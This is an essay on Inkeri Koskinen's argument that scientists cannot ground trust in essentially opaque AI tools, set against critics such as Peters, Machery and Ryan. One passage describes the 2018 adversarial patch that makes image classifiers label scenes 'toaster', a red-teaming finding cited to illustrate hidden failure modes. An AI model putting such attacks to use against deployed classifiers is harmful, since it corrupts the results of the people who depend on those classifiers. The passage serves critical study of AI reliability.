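# Inkeri Koskinen on trust and reliance in scientists' use of opaque AI

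## Why Koskinen says scientists must trust one another, not just rely on one another

Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists who work together must trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between people who can answer for what they do. Scientists can rely on a computer program but cannot trust it, because it cannot answer for anything. She concludes that philosophers have no adequate account of science that depends on AI tools whose workings nobody fully understands, because nobody can take informed responsibility for how such a tool works.

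Koskinen is a philosopher of science at the University of Helsinki. Her paper appeared in the journal *Social Epistemology*, which shares its name with the philosophical study of how people gain knowledge from one another and in groups. Much of the paper is about people rather than machines. Her argument about AI starts from a claim about how collaborative science works, which she takes from other philosophers in the field and says she finds convincing. She calls it the "necessary trust view".

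### Trust and reliance

People speak of trusting both their cars and their sisters, but philosophers usually distinguish reliance from trust, using a test that goes back to the moral philosopher Annette Baier. When something we merely rely on fails, we feel disappointed, whereas someone we trust can betray us. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will.

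For Baier, trusting someone differs from merely relying on them because it means counting on their good will. After a poisoning scare, customers may keep buying food from the local shop because they expect the owner to protect his profits, in which case they rely on him. They also trust him if they count on him to want his customers unharmed. Trust therefore carries a particular risk, which she describes as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

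Annette Baier's own wording of the test was milder than the version later writers use. She wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later paper on the distinction, criticizes most of the literature for ignoring the second half of the phrase. That half is useful in science, because a colleague who measures carelessly lets her team down and the team can hold her to account, even if "betrayal" seems too strong a word. When an alarm clock breaks, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, its owner has nobody to blame, except perhaps the people who made it.

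Koskinen arranges accounts of trust on a scale from thin to thick, according to how much they require. The philosopher Philip Nickel's account is near the thin end. It defines trusting something as believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. By this definition, a person can trust a machine. At the thick end, trust has moral and emotional weight, as it does between friends, who tend to keep trusting each other despite evidence of unreliability.

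Koskinen has a fairly thick kind of trust in mind, which requires a person who can bear responsibility and could betray us, but does not require affection. This protects her from some familiar objections to Baier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we seem to trust strangers without presuming their good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Koskinen's view allows for trust in strangers, because a scientist who accepts a stranger's data counts on the stranger's honesty and care, which need no friendly feeling. Her view is also consistent with the trickster case, because it requires a responsible agent for trust without treating all dependence on such agents as trust.

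### Why collaboration seems to need trust

The current discussion began with the philosopher John Hardwig. His paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a particle physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. William Bugg, a physicist on the project, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and the team then split into five geographic groups to analyse it. They measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles, the short-lived particles they were looking for. No single person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in their article.

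Philosophers call this condition epistemic dependence, meaning that a person holds a belief for which someone else has the evidence. In Hardwig's analysis, person A has evidence for a claim, p. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that B can then rationally believe p. B's reasons are odd, however, because they do not add to the evidence for p. They are evidence that A has made the necessary inquiry and knows the subject.

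It follows that the quality of B's belief depends on what sort of person A is. Rolin's *Trust in Science* (2020) summarises a later paper in which Hardwig said that B must count on A to be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of A's own knowledge. Competence alone is not enough, since a competent person can lie. Hardwig also left open whether an individual scientist can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or whether only the group can know it. Koskinen repeats the question without settling it. Her argument does not need an answer, because either way the group's members must accept work that they have not checked.

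Scientists could have checked some of that work if they had wanted to. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, Wagenknecht (2014) drew on field observation of scientists and philosophical theory to distinguish such cases from those where they could not. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to carry out the colleague's share of the work and to assess it in depth. It is translucent if she has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague. Many real cases fall somewhere between. The argument for trust is strongest where dependence is opaque, because the scientist could not check the work herself even with unlimited time.

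The philosopher Torsten Wilholt gives a reason to doubt that scientists need only a good forecast of whether their colleagues' results will be right. Evidence rarely settles a scientific question completely, so someone must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and that decision depends on which mistake would do more harm. A toxicologist, for example, must weigh the harm of declaring a dangerous chemical safe against the harm of banning a harmless one. As Rolin explains Wilholt's argument, accepting a scientist's word also means trusting her to understand this responsibility and judge well. A record of accurate measurements does not show that she will, because two equally accurate toxicologists could accept different levels of uncertainty. A team can reduce what its members take on trust by agreeing on its main thresholds in advance, but Koskinen points out that such trade-offs arise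 throughout the research process.

If fraud ruins careers, scientists have a selfish reason to be honest. Rolin reports the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold's argument that colleagues can rely on this self-interest instead of moral trust only if the community always detects and punishes misconduct. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued, but they do not audit every stage of the research, and universities and journals can impose discipline only locally. Heavier monitoring might even backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations. Rolin's own, moderate conclusion is that evidence about incentives and evidence about character supplement each other. This is compatible with the necessary trust view, which requires only that incentives are never enough on their own.

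Finally, people carry out the controls, so each check on one scientist creates a new dependence on another. An author who depends on peer review, for example, depends on anonymous reviewers to have read the paper honestly and thoroughly. Koskinen quotes the epistemologist Sanford Goldberg, who describes a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities".

### Why this trust is not blind

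The necessary trust view is partly a claim about how scientists ought to behave. It holds that they should have grounds for their trust, and Koskinen describes the arrangements that supply these grounds. Training gives some assurance that a colleague knows the accepted methods. Critical discussion and peer review expose mistakes. Documentation lets another expert retrace the work, which is especially important because researchers are not fully aware of their own background assumptions and so cannot report everything that shaped a result. Most of this checking never takes place. Hardwig observes that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems fishy. But a scientist's colleagues know that the record makes a check possible.

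Scientists also test their colleagues in smaller ways, by asking questions and comparing the answers with what they already know. In a later study of research groups, which Rolin cites, Wagenknecht found that trust in a colleague comes in degrees and is rarely the only reason for believing what the colleague reports. A physicist, for example, may understand half of a chemist's reasoning and take the rest on trust.

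The grounds for trusting one person include the work of reviewers and teachers whom one must also trust, so the reasoning seems circular. This would be a serious fault if one person filled all these roles. In practice, the author, the reviewer and the rival who repeats the experiment are different people, often with different interests, and a false result survives only if all of them miss it. The controls reduce how much depends on any one person's honesty, but never to zero.

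### An example: three scientists and a river

Suppose three scientists want to know whether an industrial chemical in a river damages fish livers. A chemist measures the concentration of the chemical at several sites. A pathologist examines slices of liver under a microscope and grades the damage. A statistician combines the two sets of figures and finds that damage rises with concentration. The chemist and the statistician cannot grade tissue, the pathologist cannot judge the statistical model, and neither the pathologist nor the statistician could recognise a faulty chemical analysis. So none of them can vouch for the whole paper, although all three sign it.

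The pathologist sees many borderline samples. Counting them as damaged raises the team's risk of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises its risk of missing real harm. Her choice affects the result, but her colleagues may not see it in the table of grades she gives them. They depend on her sense of what matters as well as her skill with a microscope.

Suppose the concentrations turn out to be wrong. If the measuring instrument drifted although the chemist had calibrated it properly, the team is unlucky and disappointed. But if he skipped the calibration and invented the entries in the log, the team has a complaint against him, even though the statistician may have received the same wrong numbers in either case. His training, the log, and the frozen water samples that a second chemist could measure again gave the team reasonable grounds for accepting his figures. If that second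 chemist exposes the fraud, the pathologist and the statistician will be taking the second chemist's word for it.

### Could scientists manage with reliance alone?

Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that such a team could do without trust. *Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025, *Philosophy of Science*) considers only communication between scientists and redefines trust and reliance. To trust a scientist is to be disposed to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports. Reliance is the same disposition, but based on the weaker assumption that she *can* have good reasons and *tries* to have them.

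Machery's main illustration of reliance comes from baseball. Even the best hitters miss more often than they hit, so a manager who assumed that a given player would hit the ball would usually be wrong. The manager still puts the player in the line-up because the player is able to hit and will try. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from someone who admits to being unsure, and then ask the next person they meet. Machery thinks reliance is justified when it rests on real indicators of the other person's competence and intentions. A scientist who relies on a colleague in this way can use the colleague's result while suspending judgement about whether it is well founded.

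Machery grants that scientists usually trust their collaborators, but he questions whether they must, and he wants science to have something to fall back on if the trust proves unjustified. He quotes Rosalind Coleman, a senior researcher who stopped reviewing the original data of a postdoctoral fellow in her laboratory after his exciting first results, and then discovered that he had been making up data. Machery's advice to someone in her position is to "Rely on, and verify." The case weakens the necessary trust view less than it might seem to, because that view also requires trust to have grounds, and Coleman had stopped looking for them.

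Machery defines trust as a belief about success with no moral content, and he sets Baier's distinction aside in a footnote as irrelevant to his purpose. Showing that science can do without that belief therefore does not show that it can do without thick trust. But Machery adds that the person relied on may be trying out of habit or self-interest, and he doubts that scientists must assume any moral concern in their colleagues. These points weaken the premise that Koskinen adopts. If Machery is right, the statistician in the river study can use the chemist's figures without assuming anything about the chemist's moral character.

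He also has a point about caution. If three contributions each have a 90 per cent chance of resting on good reasons, and the chances are independent, all three will do so only about 73 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that every contribution rests on good reasons will overlook this. Defenders of trust can accept the point, since Wagenknecht's evidence suggests that scientists already trust one another to varying degrees, but it counts against any version of their view that treats a colleague's word as settled.

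But Machery's account also supports much of the premise. Nobody can rely on a thermometer in his sense, because it has no intentions, so his reliance is a richer attitude than the reliance Koskinen contrasts with trust. His scientists still depend on people and need evidence of what those people intend. His advice to verify is also harder to follow where dependence is opaque. The statistician cannot inspect the chemistry and must ask another chemist, whose competence and intentions then matter too.

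Koskinen needs colleagues who can be held responsible, and a colleague can try to have good reasons without meeting that condition. She therefore has to draw on Wilholt's point about value judgements and Frost-Arnold's point about misconduct that goes undetected or unpunished. The pathologist may sincerely try to grade every sample well and still set the cutoff between grades where her colleagues would find it indefensible. The chemist may report his figures honestly but steal the statistician's next idea.

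## How opaque AI leaves no one to answer for the tool

Scientists used equipment they did not understand long before they used AI. The statistician in the river study cannot explain how the chemist's measuring instrument works, and the chemist may know how to run it without knowing the physics. Philosophers who defend the necessary trust view have written little about such cases because they were interested in dependence between people. Koskinen therefore reconstructs what they would say about instruments and argues that this account fails for many AI applications.

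### Trusting the people who build instruments

When people cross a bridge, Koskinen writes, they trust the engineers and builders responsible for it rather than the bridge. In the same way, a scientist who uses an instrument she does not understand trusts the people who designed and built it, who do understand it. She trusts them to have followed accepted procedures, so that the instrument is reliable, and to have made acceptable value judgements where the design required them. For example, the maker of a chemical detector may have to choose the lowest concentration that it reports. A high limit reduces false alarms, but it also leaves traces unreported that might do harm.

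On this account, scientists who depend on an instrument also depend on other scientists. Users don't need to understand the instrument themselves, as long as someone in the research group or the wider community knows how it works and can answer for it.

Some philosophers think that people can also trust objects directly. C. Thi Nguyen describes a climber who trusts a rope in the sense of no longer questioning whether it will hold. Koskinen does not dispute that people can take this attitude, but she argues that a responsible scientist needs good reasons to take it. For ordinary instruments, those reasons include trust in the people who made them.

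Koskinen regards this arrangement as an accident of history. Until recently, whenever scientists depended on something they could not check, a person behind it understood it, or at least everyone assumed so.

### Essential epistemic opacity

Koskinen explains what has changed using the work of the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to the knowledge it produces. Usually the person can remedy this by learning. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant.

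This definition is stricter than the everyday sense of "black box". A bank may refuse to tell applicants how its software judges loan applications, but it could tell them. Koskinen excludes such secrecy from her argument. Essential opacity comes from the limits of human minds, so neither disclosure nor training can remove it.

Humphreys wrote in 2009 about computer simulations, whose calculations were already too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Koskinen applies the idea to machine learning programs, such as image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Developers give a classifier labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so the developers don't write the sorting rules themselves. They can describe this procedure and print out every number, and still be unable to explain why the program classified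 a particular picture as it did.

Humphreys noticed that opaque programs resemble large collaborations, in which no one person understands the whole process. Koskinen thinks the two differ in whether anyone can answer for the work. In the physics experiment with 99 authors, different people understood different parts, and each part had someone who could answer for it, whereas no one has that kind of understanding of an essentially opaque program or can answer for it in that way.

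### The argument step by step

Her argument can take the following form:

1. Collaborating scientists must accept work that they cannot check, and they may do so only if they have grounds to trust someone who answers for it.
2. Scientists can trust only agents who are able to take responsibility for what they do.
3. An AI application is not such an agent, so someone else must answer for it.
4. To answer for an instrument in the way that science requires, a person must understand how it works, including any value judgements built into it.
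5. Many AI applications used in science are essentially opaque to all human beings, including their developers.
6. Therefore nobody can answer for these applications in the way that science requires.
7. Therefore scientists who use them to support their claims depend on something for which they have no grounds for trust, and the necessary trust view cannot accommodate this.

Koskinen concludes that a well-supported theory of how science works does not fit what many scientists now do. She does not conclude that they should give up opaque AI tools, which she calls highly useful. A critic could reject the theory, as Machery might. Peters, her main critic so far, accepts the theory but denies that answering for a tool requires understanding it as fully as Koskinen supposes.

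The river study shows why Koskinen thinks understanding matters. Suppose the team has 50,000 images of fish liver and replaces the pathologist with an image classifier. The pathologist had to decide how to grade borderline samples, and her colleagues trusted her to decide acceptably. The classifier now grades those samples. Its developers can choose the overall balance between false alarms and missed damage by moving the score above which a sample counts as damaged, but they did not choose which kinds of borderline sample score high. The classifier might therefore tend to miss early damage in one species without anyone having decided that it should, and perhaps without anyone knowing.

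Koskinen's example of such a hidden weakness is a small, round patch of jumbled colours that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. Anyone can print the patch and place it in a scene, and image classifiers will then label a photograph of the scene "toaster", whatever the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. Brown and colleagues believe that the patch exploits the way people set up the task: a photograph may show several things but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to find the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object. Koskinen adds that it is not entirely clear why the patch works, and that biased training data are not the cause.

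Developers can now guard against the patch, but they discovered the weakness by attacking classifiers rather than by deducing it from how classifiers work, as an optician can deduce where a lens will distort. Anyone can see that a photograph of a seagull does not show a toaster, but a scientist who uses a classifier on 50,000 liver samples has to worry about mistakes that look like ordinary results.

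The argument applies only when the AI's output, such as the classifier's grades, is itself the evidence. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI only to come up with hypotheses and then justify them by other means. If the classifier's output suggests that damage is worst downstream of one factory, and the chemist and the pathologist then confirm this with their own methods, it does not matter how the classifier arrived at it.

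### Quasi-agents and extended agents

Koskinen considers whether a different view of agency could restore trust. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble Space Telescope and its staff produce knowledge as a single system, but that only the people in it are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. If Giere is right, an opaque classifier becomes what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent, because scientists depend on it as they previously depended only on colleagues, yet it cannot take responsibility. Other philosophers hold that a person and a tool can form a single "extended" agent, for which the person takes responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the person to be able to respond if something goes wrong, which the user of an opaque classifier often cannot do. Andy Clark drops this requirement, since people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that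 science does not rely on memory so uncritically, and that historians, for example, refuse to accept recollections without question. Scientists may stop paying attention to a familiar microscope, but only because they or its makers could explain it if necessary. Nobody can do this for an opaque classifier, so an extended agent that includes one can accept blame but cannot explain a large part of its own work.

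### What does it take to answer for a tool?

The philosopher Uwe Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees that scientists must trust one another. He first narrows the problem by pointing out that many models scientists use, such as linear regressions and decision trees, are transparent. He also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's finding that simple models often perform as well as complex ones. Rudin's claim concerns data that already come in meaningful categories, such as age or blood pressure, so it is less helpful for photographs of liver tissue. But it shows that some scientists could avoid the problem by choosing another model.

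Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a tool can mean either fully understanding how it works internally or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks Koskinen's argument depends on the first, more demanding meaning, but that the necessary trust view needs only the second, and that developers of opaque AI can satisfy it.

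He supports this with the example of a three-year-old boy, whose brain is more complex than any existing AI. The boy's parents do not fully understand why he acts as he does, but they are commonly liable if he damages something. People can therefore be responsible for something whose workings they do not understand.

Peters also considers scientists, who Koskinen herself says are not fully aware of their own background assumptions. If nobody can answer for a process without knowing everything relevant to it, then nobody can answer for a researcher's conclusions, not even the researcher. Peters calls this absurd and infers that science deals with opaque minds through external controls such as training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results. Developers and independent auditors could set up similar controls for AI.

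He also thinks Koskinen's view could do harm. If nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system, the companies that build and sell it seem to have an excuse, and they might test their products less thoroughly than they should.

### Koskinen's reply

Koskinen replied in *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024), described here from the passages quoted in Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She distinguishes moral and legal responsibility from what she calls informed epistemic responsibility, which is the ability to answer for a result because one knows, or can find out, what it was based on. Developers can lack this ability and still be morally responsible, and sometimes legally responsible, for making tools whose results they cannot answer for in this way.

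This answers the example of the child. A father may have to pay for a window that his son broke, but it does not follow that he can vouch for the number of dead fish the boy says he saw in the river. Scientists need someone who can vouch for the tool. The distinction also answers Peters's charge, at least in its original form, that Koskinen excuses developers, because a company may be to blame for selling a tool that nobody can vouch for.

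Peters responds that developers have epistemic responsibility too. They choose the training data, attack the model to expose its weaknesses and correct the faults they find. They can also measure how much each input feature influences the model's classifications, remove a feature that has little or no influence, retrain the model and measure again. He has a point, though it covers only part of what Koskinen asks for. The developers of the liver classifier can answer for having trained it on too few species of fish, but they may be unable to say why it graded a particular sample as healthy. Koskinen requires someone who can explain the criteria for individual classifications on request.

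Koskinen answers the objection about opaque minds by arguing that scientists have to justify their conclusions publicly, but do not have to reveal how they actually reached them. Other scientists can inspect the justification, which need not resemble the original train of thought. A mathematician may guess a theorem without knowing where the guess came from, and her colleagues will not mind once she has a proof. Koskinen sees "no parity" between such a justification and a post-hoc explanation of an AI application's output, which a second method produces afterwards and which may not match the process that produced the output.

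Peters presents Koskinen with a dilemma. If a public justification must include everything that went on in the scientist's mind, scientists cannot give one. If it need not, opacity no longer seems to be the problem. Peters is right about the first half, so Koskinen cannot demand complete understanding from anyone. But Peters draws the second conclusion too quickly. The mathematician's opaque mind is harmless because others can check her proof without knowing how she thought of it. When a classifier's grade is the only evidence that a sample is damaged, there may be nothing comparable to a proof, and scientists who want to evaluate the grade have to ask how the classifier produced it.

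### The neuroradiologist

Human experts also make judgements that they cannot fully explain. Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who looks at a patient's brain scans and makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Asked to justify it, she points to amyloid plaques (deposits of protein) in a particular region, and adds that she has trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. These are strong reasons, although she cannot be sure that the plaques were what led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that an opaque model can in principle come with the same three things: a picture of the features that influenced it most, a description of its training and a record of its accuracy.

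Two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons, her training and her record, are evidence that she is reliable, and a well-tested program can match them. The third reason is the plaques, which a second neuroradiologist can examine to judge whether they support the diagnosis. She can do the same with a region that a program has highlighted, but then her own judgement supports the diagnosis, and the highlighting only shows her where to look. It also doesn't show how the program interpreted the region.

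Peters acknowledged a further difference in his first commentary: people can adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given, while current systems for explaining AI cannot. If the neuroradiologist says that plaques in this region indicate Alzheimer's, her colleagues can hold her to it when the next patient has them. Peters replies that developers can make the adjustments to the model. A person is then responsible again, but that person must first find out what criterion the model used.

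Peters accepts that no method of explanation is foolproof, but he thinks a combination can give developers confidence that they have found the features of an input that really mattered to the output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, estimate how much each feature contributed. Developers can check whether several methods pick out the same features. They can also hide a highlighted feature and see whether the model performs worse, or change one feature in an example and see whether the answer changes.

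Such tests are more useful than Koskinen allows. In the reply she denies that post-hoc explanations offer researchers "even the theoretical possibility" of checking whether classifications are morally and socially acceptable. But if changing only a patient's recorded sex changes the diagnosis, the researchers have learned something morally important about the model. The weakness of such tests is that someone has to think of the feature first. Few people would have thought to test whether a colourful sticker could make a model classify a street scene as a toaster.

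The two philosophers also disagree about what Peters is claiming. Koskinen took him to say that a researcher need only verify that an application is reliable. Peters denies this and lists other conditions: scientific experts must help design and update the model, developers must monitor and control it, and its post-hoc explanations must be sufficiently faithful to what it does. He leaves scientists and developers to decide how faithful is sufficient, depending on what is at stake in a study. Like Koskinen's, his position therefore relies on people who can answer for the tool, but it requires them to know less about it.

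Finally, Peters suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so research with opaque AI could satisfy the necessary trust view, though to a lower degree than research by people alone. This is his strongest point. Wagenknecht found that scientists already trust their colleagues to varying degrees, and no one in the river study has complete knowledge of anything. Koskinen's claim that nobody can take *full* responsibility for an opaque tool is therefore true but sets the standard too high. A weaker claim is still defensible, namely that developers can answer for a good deal about how they built and tested a classifier, but for much less about why it gave a particular answer.

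### Is the opacity really essential?

Findings from late 2026 cast some doubt on the premise that nobody can understand these programs. In October Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata also made ordinary improvements to the design of an older image classifier and found at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In November Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Someone who knew what each neuron does would still be far from knowing how thousands of them combine to produce one answer. Larger models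 also use more neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needs about twenty times as many as the smallest to process each piece of text. Humphreys's definition, which concerns all the relevant elements, may therefore still apply. But informed epistemic responsibility requires less, and a developer who could trace the main reasons for one liver grade could at least partly answer for it.

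## Mark Ryan's case against trusting AI, and where Koskinen differs

The philosopher Mark Ryan also denies that people can trust AI, whether or not it is opaque. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that real trust requires a being that has feelings or can bear moral responsibility, and that AI meets neither condition.

Ryan criticises the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The group called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the phrase to the technology itself, to the people and organisations behind it, and to the wider systems in which they use it. Ryan objects only to trusting the technology, not to trusting the people and organisations. According to *Keep Trusting*, the guidelines helped to inspire the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act.

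In 2020, Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative. Today's general-purpose models don't fit that description, but his argument also applies to them unless they have feelings or moral responsibility.

### Three accounts of trust

Ryan sorts philosophers' accounts of trust into three groups. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting, after weighing the evidence, that they will do what one is counting on them to. On the affective account, which goes back to Baier, they must also act out of goodwill and care that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, one expects them to do what they ought to, and can blame them if they do not.

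| What trust involves | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in the other's competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the other does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A particular motive | No | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

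A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident that it will arrive, believe that it drives well, and be in danger if it drives badly. AI therefore satisfies the rational account, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. He uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. On the rational account, the women can trust him because they can predict his behaviour, but Ryan finds it implausible that this is trust. He also points out that people sometimes trust those with a bad record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty.

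AI fails the affective account because it isn't moved by anyone's dependence on it, though developers can program it to imitate concern. It fails the normative account because it cannot understand what someone expects of it, decide whether that is morally right, and bear the blame for its choice. Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's story of a robot chauffeur that won't drive through a red light, although Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that the robot has not betrayed him, because its programming left it no alternative.

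Defenders of the rational account could reply that Ryan has made betrayal part of the meaning of trust and then faulted them for leaving it out. His employer example will persuade mainly those who already share his intuition. Both sides agree that people can make well-founded predictions about AI but disagree about whether to call this trust, so Ryan needs to show that the choice of word matters.

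### Why Ryan thinks the word does harm

Ryan gives three reasons for avoiding the phrase "trustworthy AI": it devalues trust between people, it encourages people to think of machines as human, and it diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the technology. He develops the third reason most fully, in reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that developers have too little control over learning machines to be fairly held responsible for what the machines do. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He would welcome it if liability made companies more cautious.

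Ryan applies the same reasoning to networks of people and software. Tavani and Jeff Buechner suggest that people can trust such a network as a whole, including its artificial members, and give eBay as an example. Ryan replies that eBay's users rely on its software but trust the company and its staff. He recommends speaking of "reliable AI" and focusing on making organisations trustworthy.

Ryan presents no evidence that the word "trustworthy" has these effects. The expert group asked for mechanisms to ensure accountability for AI systems, in a passage he quotes with approval, so it did not think that calling AI trustworthy excused anyone from accountability. *Trust in Medical AI* also offers a way to avoid treating machines as human, by distinguishing trust between people from trust between people and AI. Both involve features such as reliance and vulnerability, but they differ ethically.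 Empirical research would be needed to show whether ordinary users would distinguish the two.

### How Koskinen's argument differs

Koskinen does not discuss Ryan in her 2023 paper, and their arguments only partly overlap. In a sentence that Peters quotes, she says scientists cannot have well-grounded trust when they use opaque AI, because the applications "are not appropriate trustees" and because people cannot take appropriate responsibility for them. Ryan also argues that the applications are not appropriate trustees. But when he tells people to trust developers and organisations instead, he assumes that these can take responsibility.

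Ryan's and Koskinen's views are compatible because Ryan is concerned with who should bear the blame when AI harms someone, while Koskinen is concerned with informed epistemic responsibility.

But this means Ryan's advice does not solve Koskinen's problem. Suppose the river team stops calling its liver classifier trustworthy and instead trusts the company that built it. The company is honest and promises to pay for any harm its mistakes cause. The team still does not know whether the classifier misses early damage in one species of fish. The company may not know either, and being held liable in court would not give it that knowledge.

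Calling AI "reliable" leaves the same gap, because someone has to establish that it is reliable. Ryan treats this as a matter of "technological robustness", not as a deep philosophical problem. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide whom to blame, but for Koskinen the philosophical problem is who can vouch for the tool.

Different discoveries would also undermine their conclusions. If researchers learned to explain image classifiers completely, Koskinen's problem would disappear, because someone could then answer for them as an engineer answers for a bridge. Ryan would still deny that anyone could trust them. If philosophers showed that people can genuinely trust machines, Ryan would be wrong, but the river team would know no more about its classifier.

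### Accounts that allow trust in machines

Several philosophers do think that people can trust machines. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that trust in a car is more than trust in its maker. A driver who turns the key is relying on the ignition to fire, not on Honda's employees to do anything at that moment. Her attitude is trust, in his view, because she feels entitled to the car's performance, since it is *supposed* to start. This explains why people get angry at machines. A gambler who has bet on heads has no reason to be angry at a coin that lands tails, but may reasonably be annoyed at a coin that a vending machine rejects.

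Nickel does not claim that the driver can make a moral complaint against the car. In an earlier paper, *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?*, he, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes conclude that any useful notion of trustworthy technology must differ significantly from trustworthiness in people. He and Ryan therefore disagree more about how broadly to use the word "trust" than about machines.

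Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, goes further and defends a sense in which objects can betray us. He uses "trust" for the attitude of a climber who has stopped questioning her rope. Minor doubts do not destroy this trust, so a pedestrian can notice one uneven paving stone and still trust the pavement. But after an earthquake, survivors say that the ground has betrayed them. They still have to rely on it, but they can no longer forget about it. Nguyen explains that people make such things part of how they act, much like their own memory and hands, and feel betrayed when a part of themselves fails. He does not think that the ground deserves moral criticism, and he presents this unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust between people.

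Nguyen also denies that trust in an object is always trust in its makers. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, not what the manufacturer intended. He adds that people now trust machine learning programs whose makers do not understand them. Koskinen starts from the same fact and concludes that scientists lack grounds for such trust.

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, begin with trustworthiness instead. In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), they define it as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that AI has obligations because it has functions. A diagnostic program ought to diagnose correctly, just as a heart ought to pump blood, because that is its function. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they hold that functions can come from a designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance.

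Critics object that, on this account, AI could betray us. Kelp and Simion reply with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If someone who always brings extra sandwiches to work brings none one day, his colleagues may be disappointed, but they had only predicted the sandwiches and were not entitled to them. An AI system's function, by contrast, entitles its users to expect that it will do its job. If that entitlement is what separates trust from reliance, people can trust AI and it can betray them. Kelp and Simion also point out that AI diagnoses certain cancers much better than doctors do, and that patients who do not trust it may refuse to rely on it. This is a good reason to want patients to accept accurate tools, but a weaker reason for calling their attitude "trust".

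J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the harder case of YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and would then seem to count as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, which is all their account implies. This answer is consistent but gives scientists little help. The liver classifier could fulfil the function of reproducing the labels in its training data while repeating every mistake the labellers made. If its function is instead to detect damage, the team still has to find out whether it does so.

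### Felt trust and justified reliance

Koskinen responds to accounts such as Nguyen's by distinguishing whether a person can feel trust in an instrument from when a responsible scientist is justified in relying on it. She says only the second question matters to the necessary trust view.

A person's feeling of trust may not match her justification for it. After a year with the classifier, the river team's statistician might stop wondering whether its grades are right, but her ease would be no evidence that they are. Beginner climbers, by contrast, may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still be unable to stop worrying, so the climbing trainer Arno Ilgner has them practise falling until it bores them. Nguyen himself distinguishes what it is to trust something from the basis on which a person came to trust it. He also warns that people can be gullible about technology, letting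 new devices shape their thinking without considering the risks.

Koskinen's distinction is less effective against the other accounts, which are not only about feelings. For Kelp and Simion, an AI system can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it. For Nickel, trust includes a judgement that something is worth relying on, and he discusses at length what would justify that judgement. To answer these accounts, Koskinen also needs her point that an instrument cannot take responsibility for value judgements, such as where to draw the line between healthy and damaged tissue.

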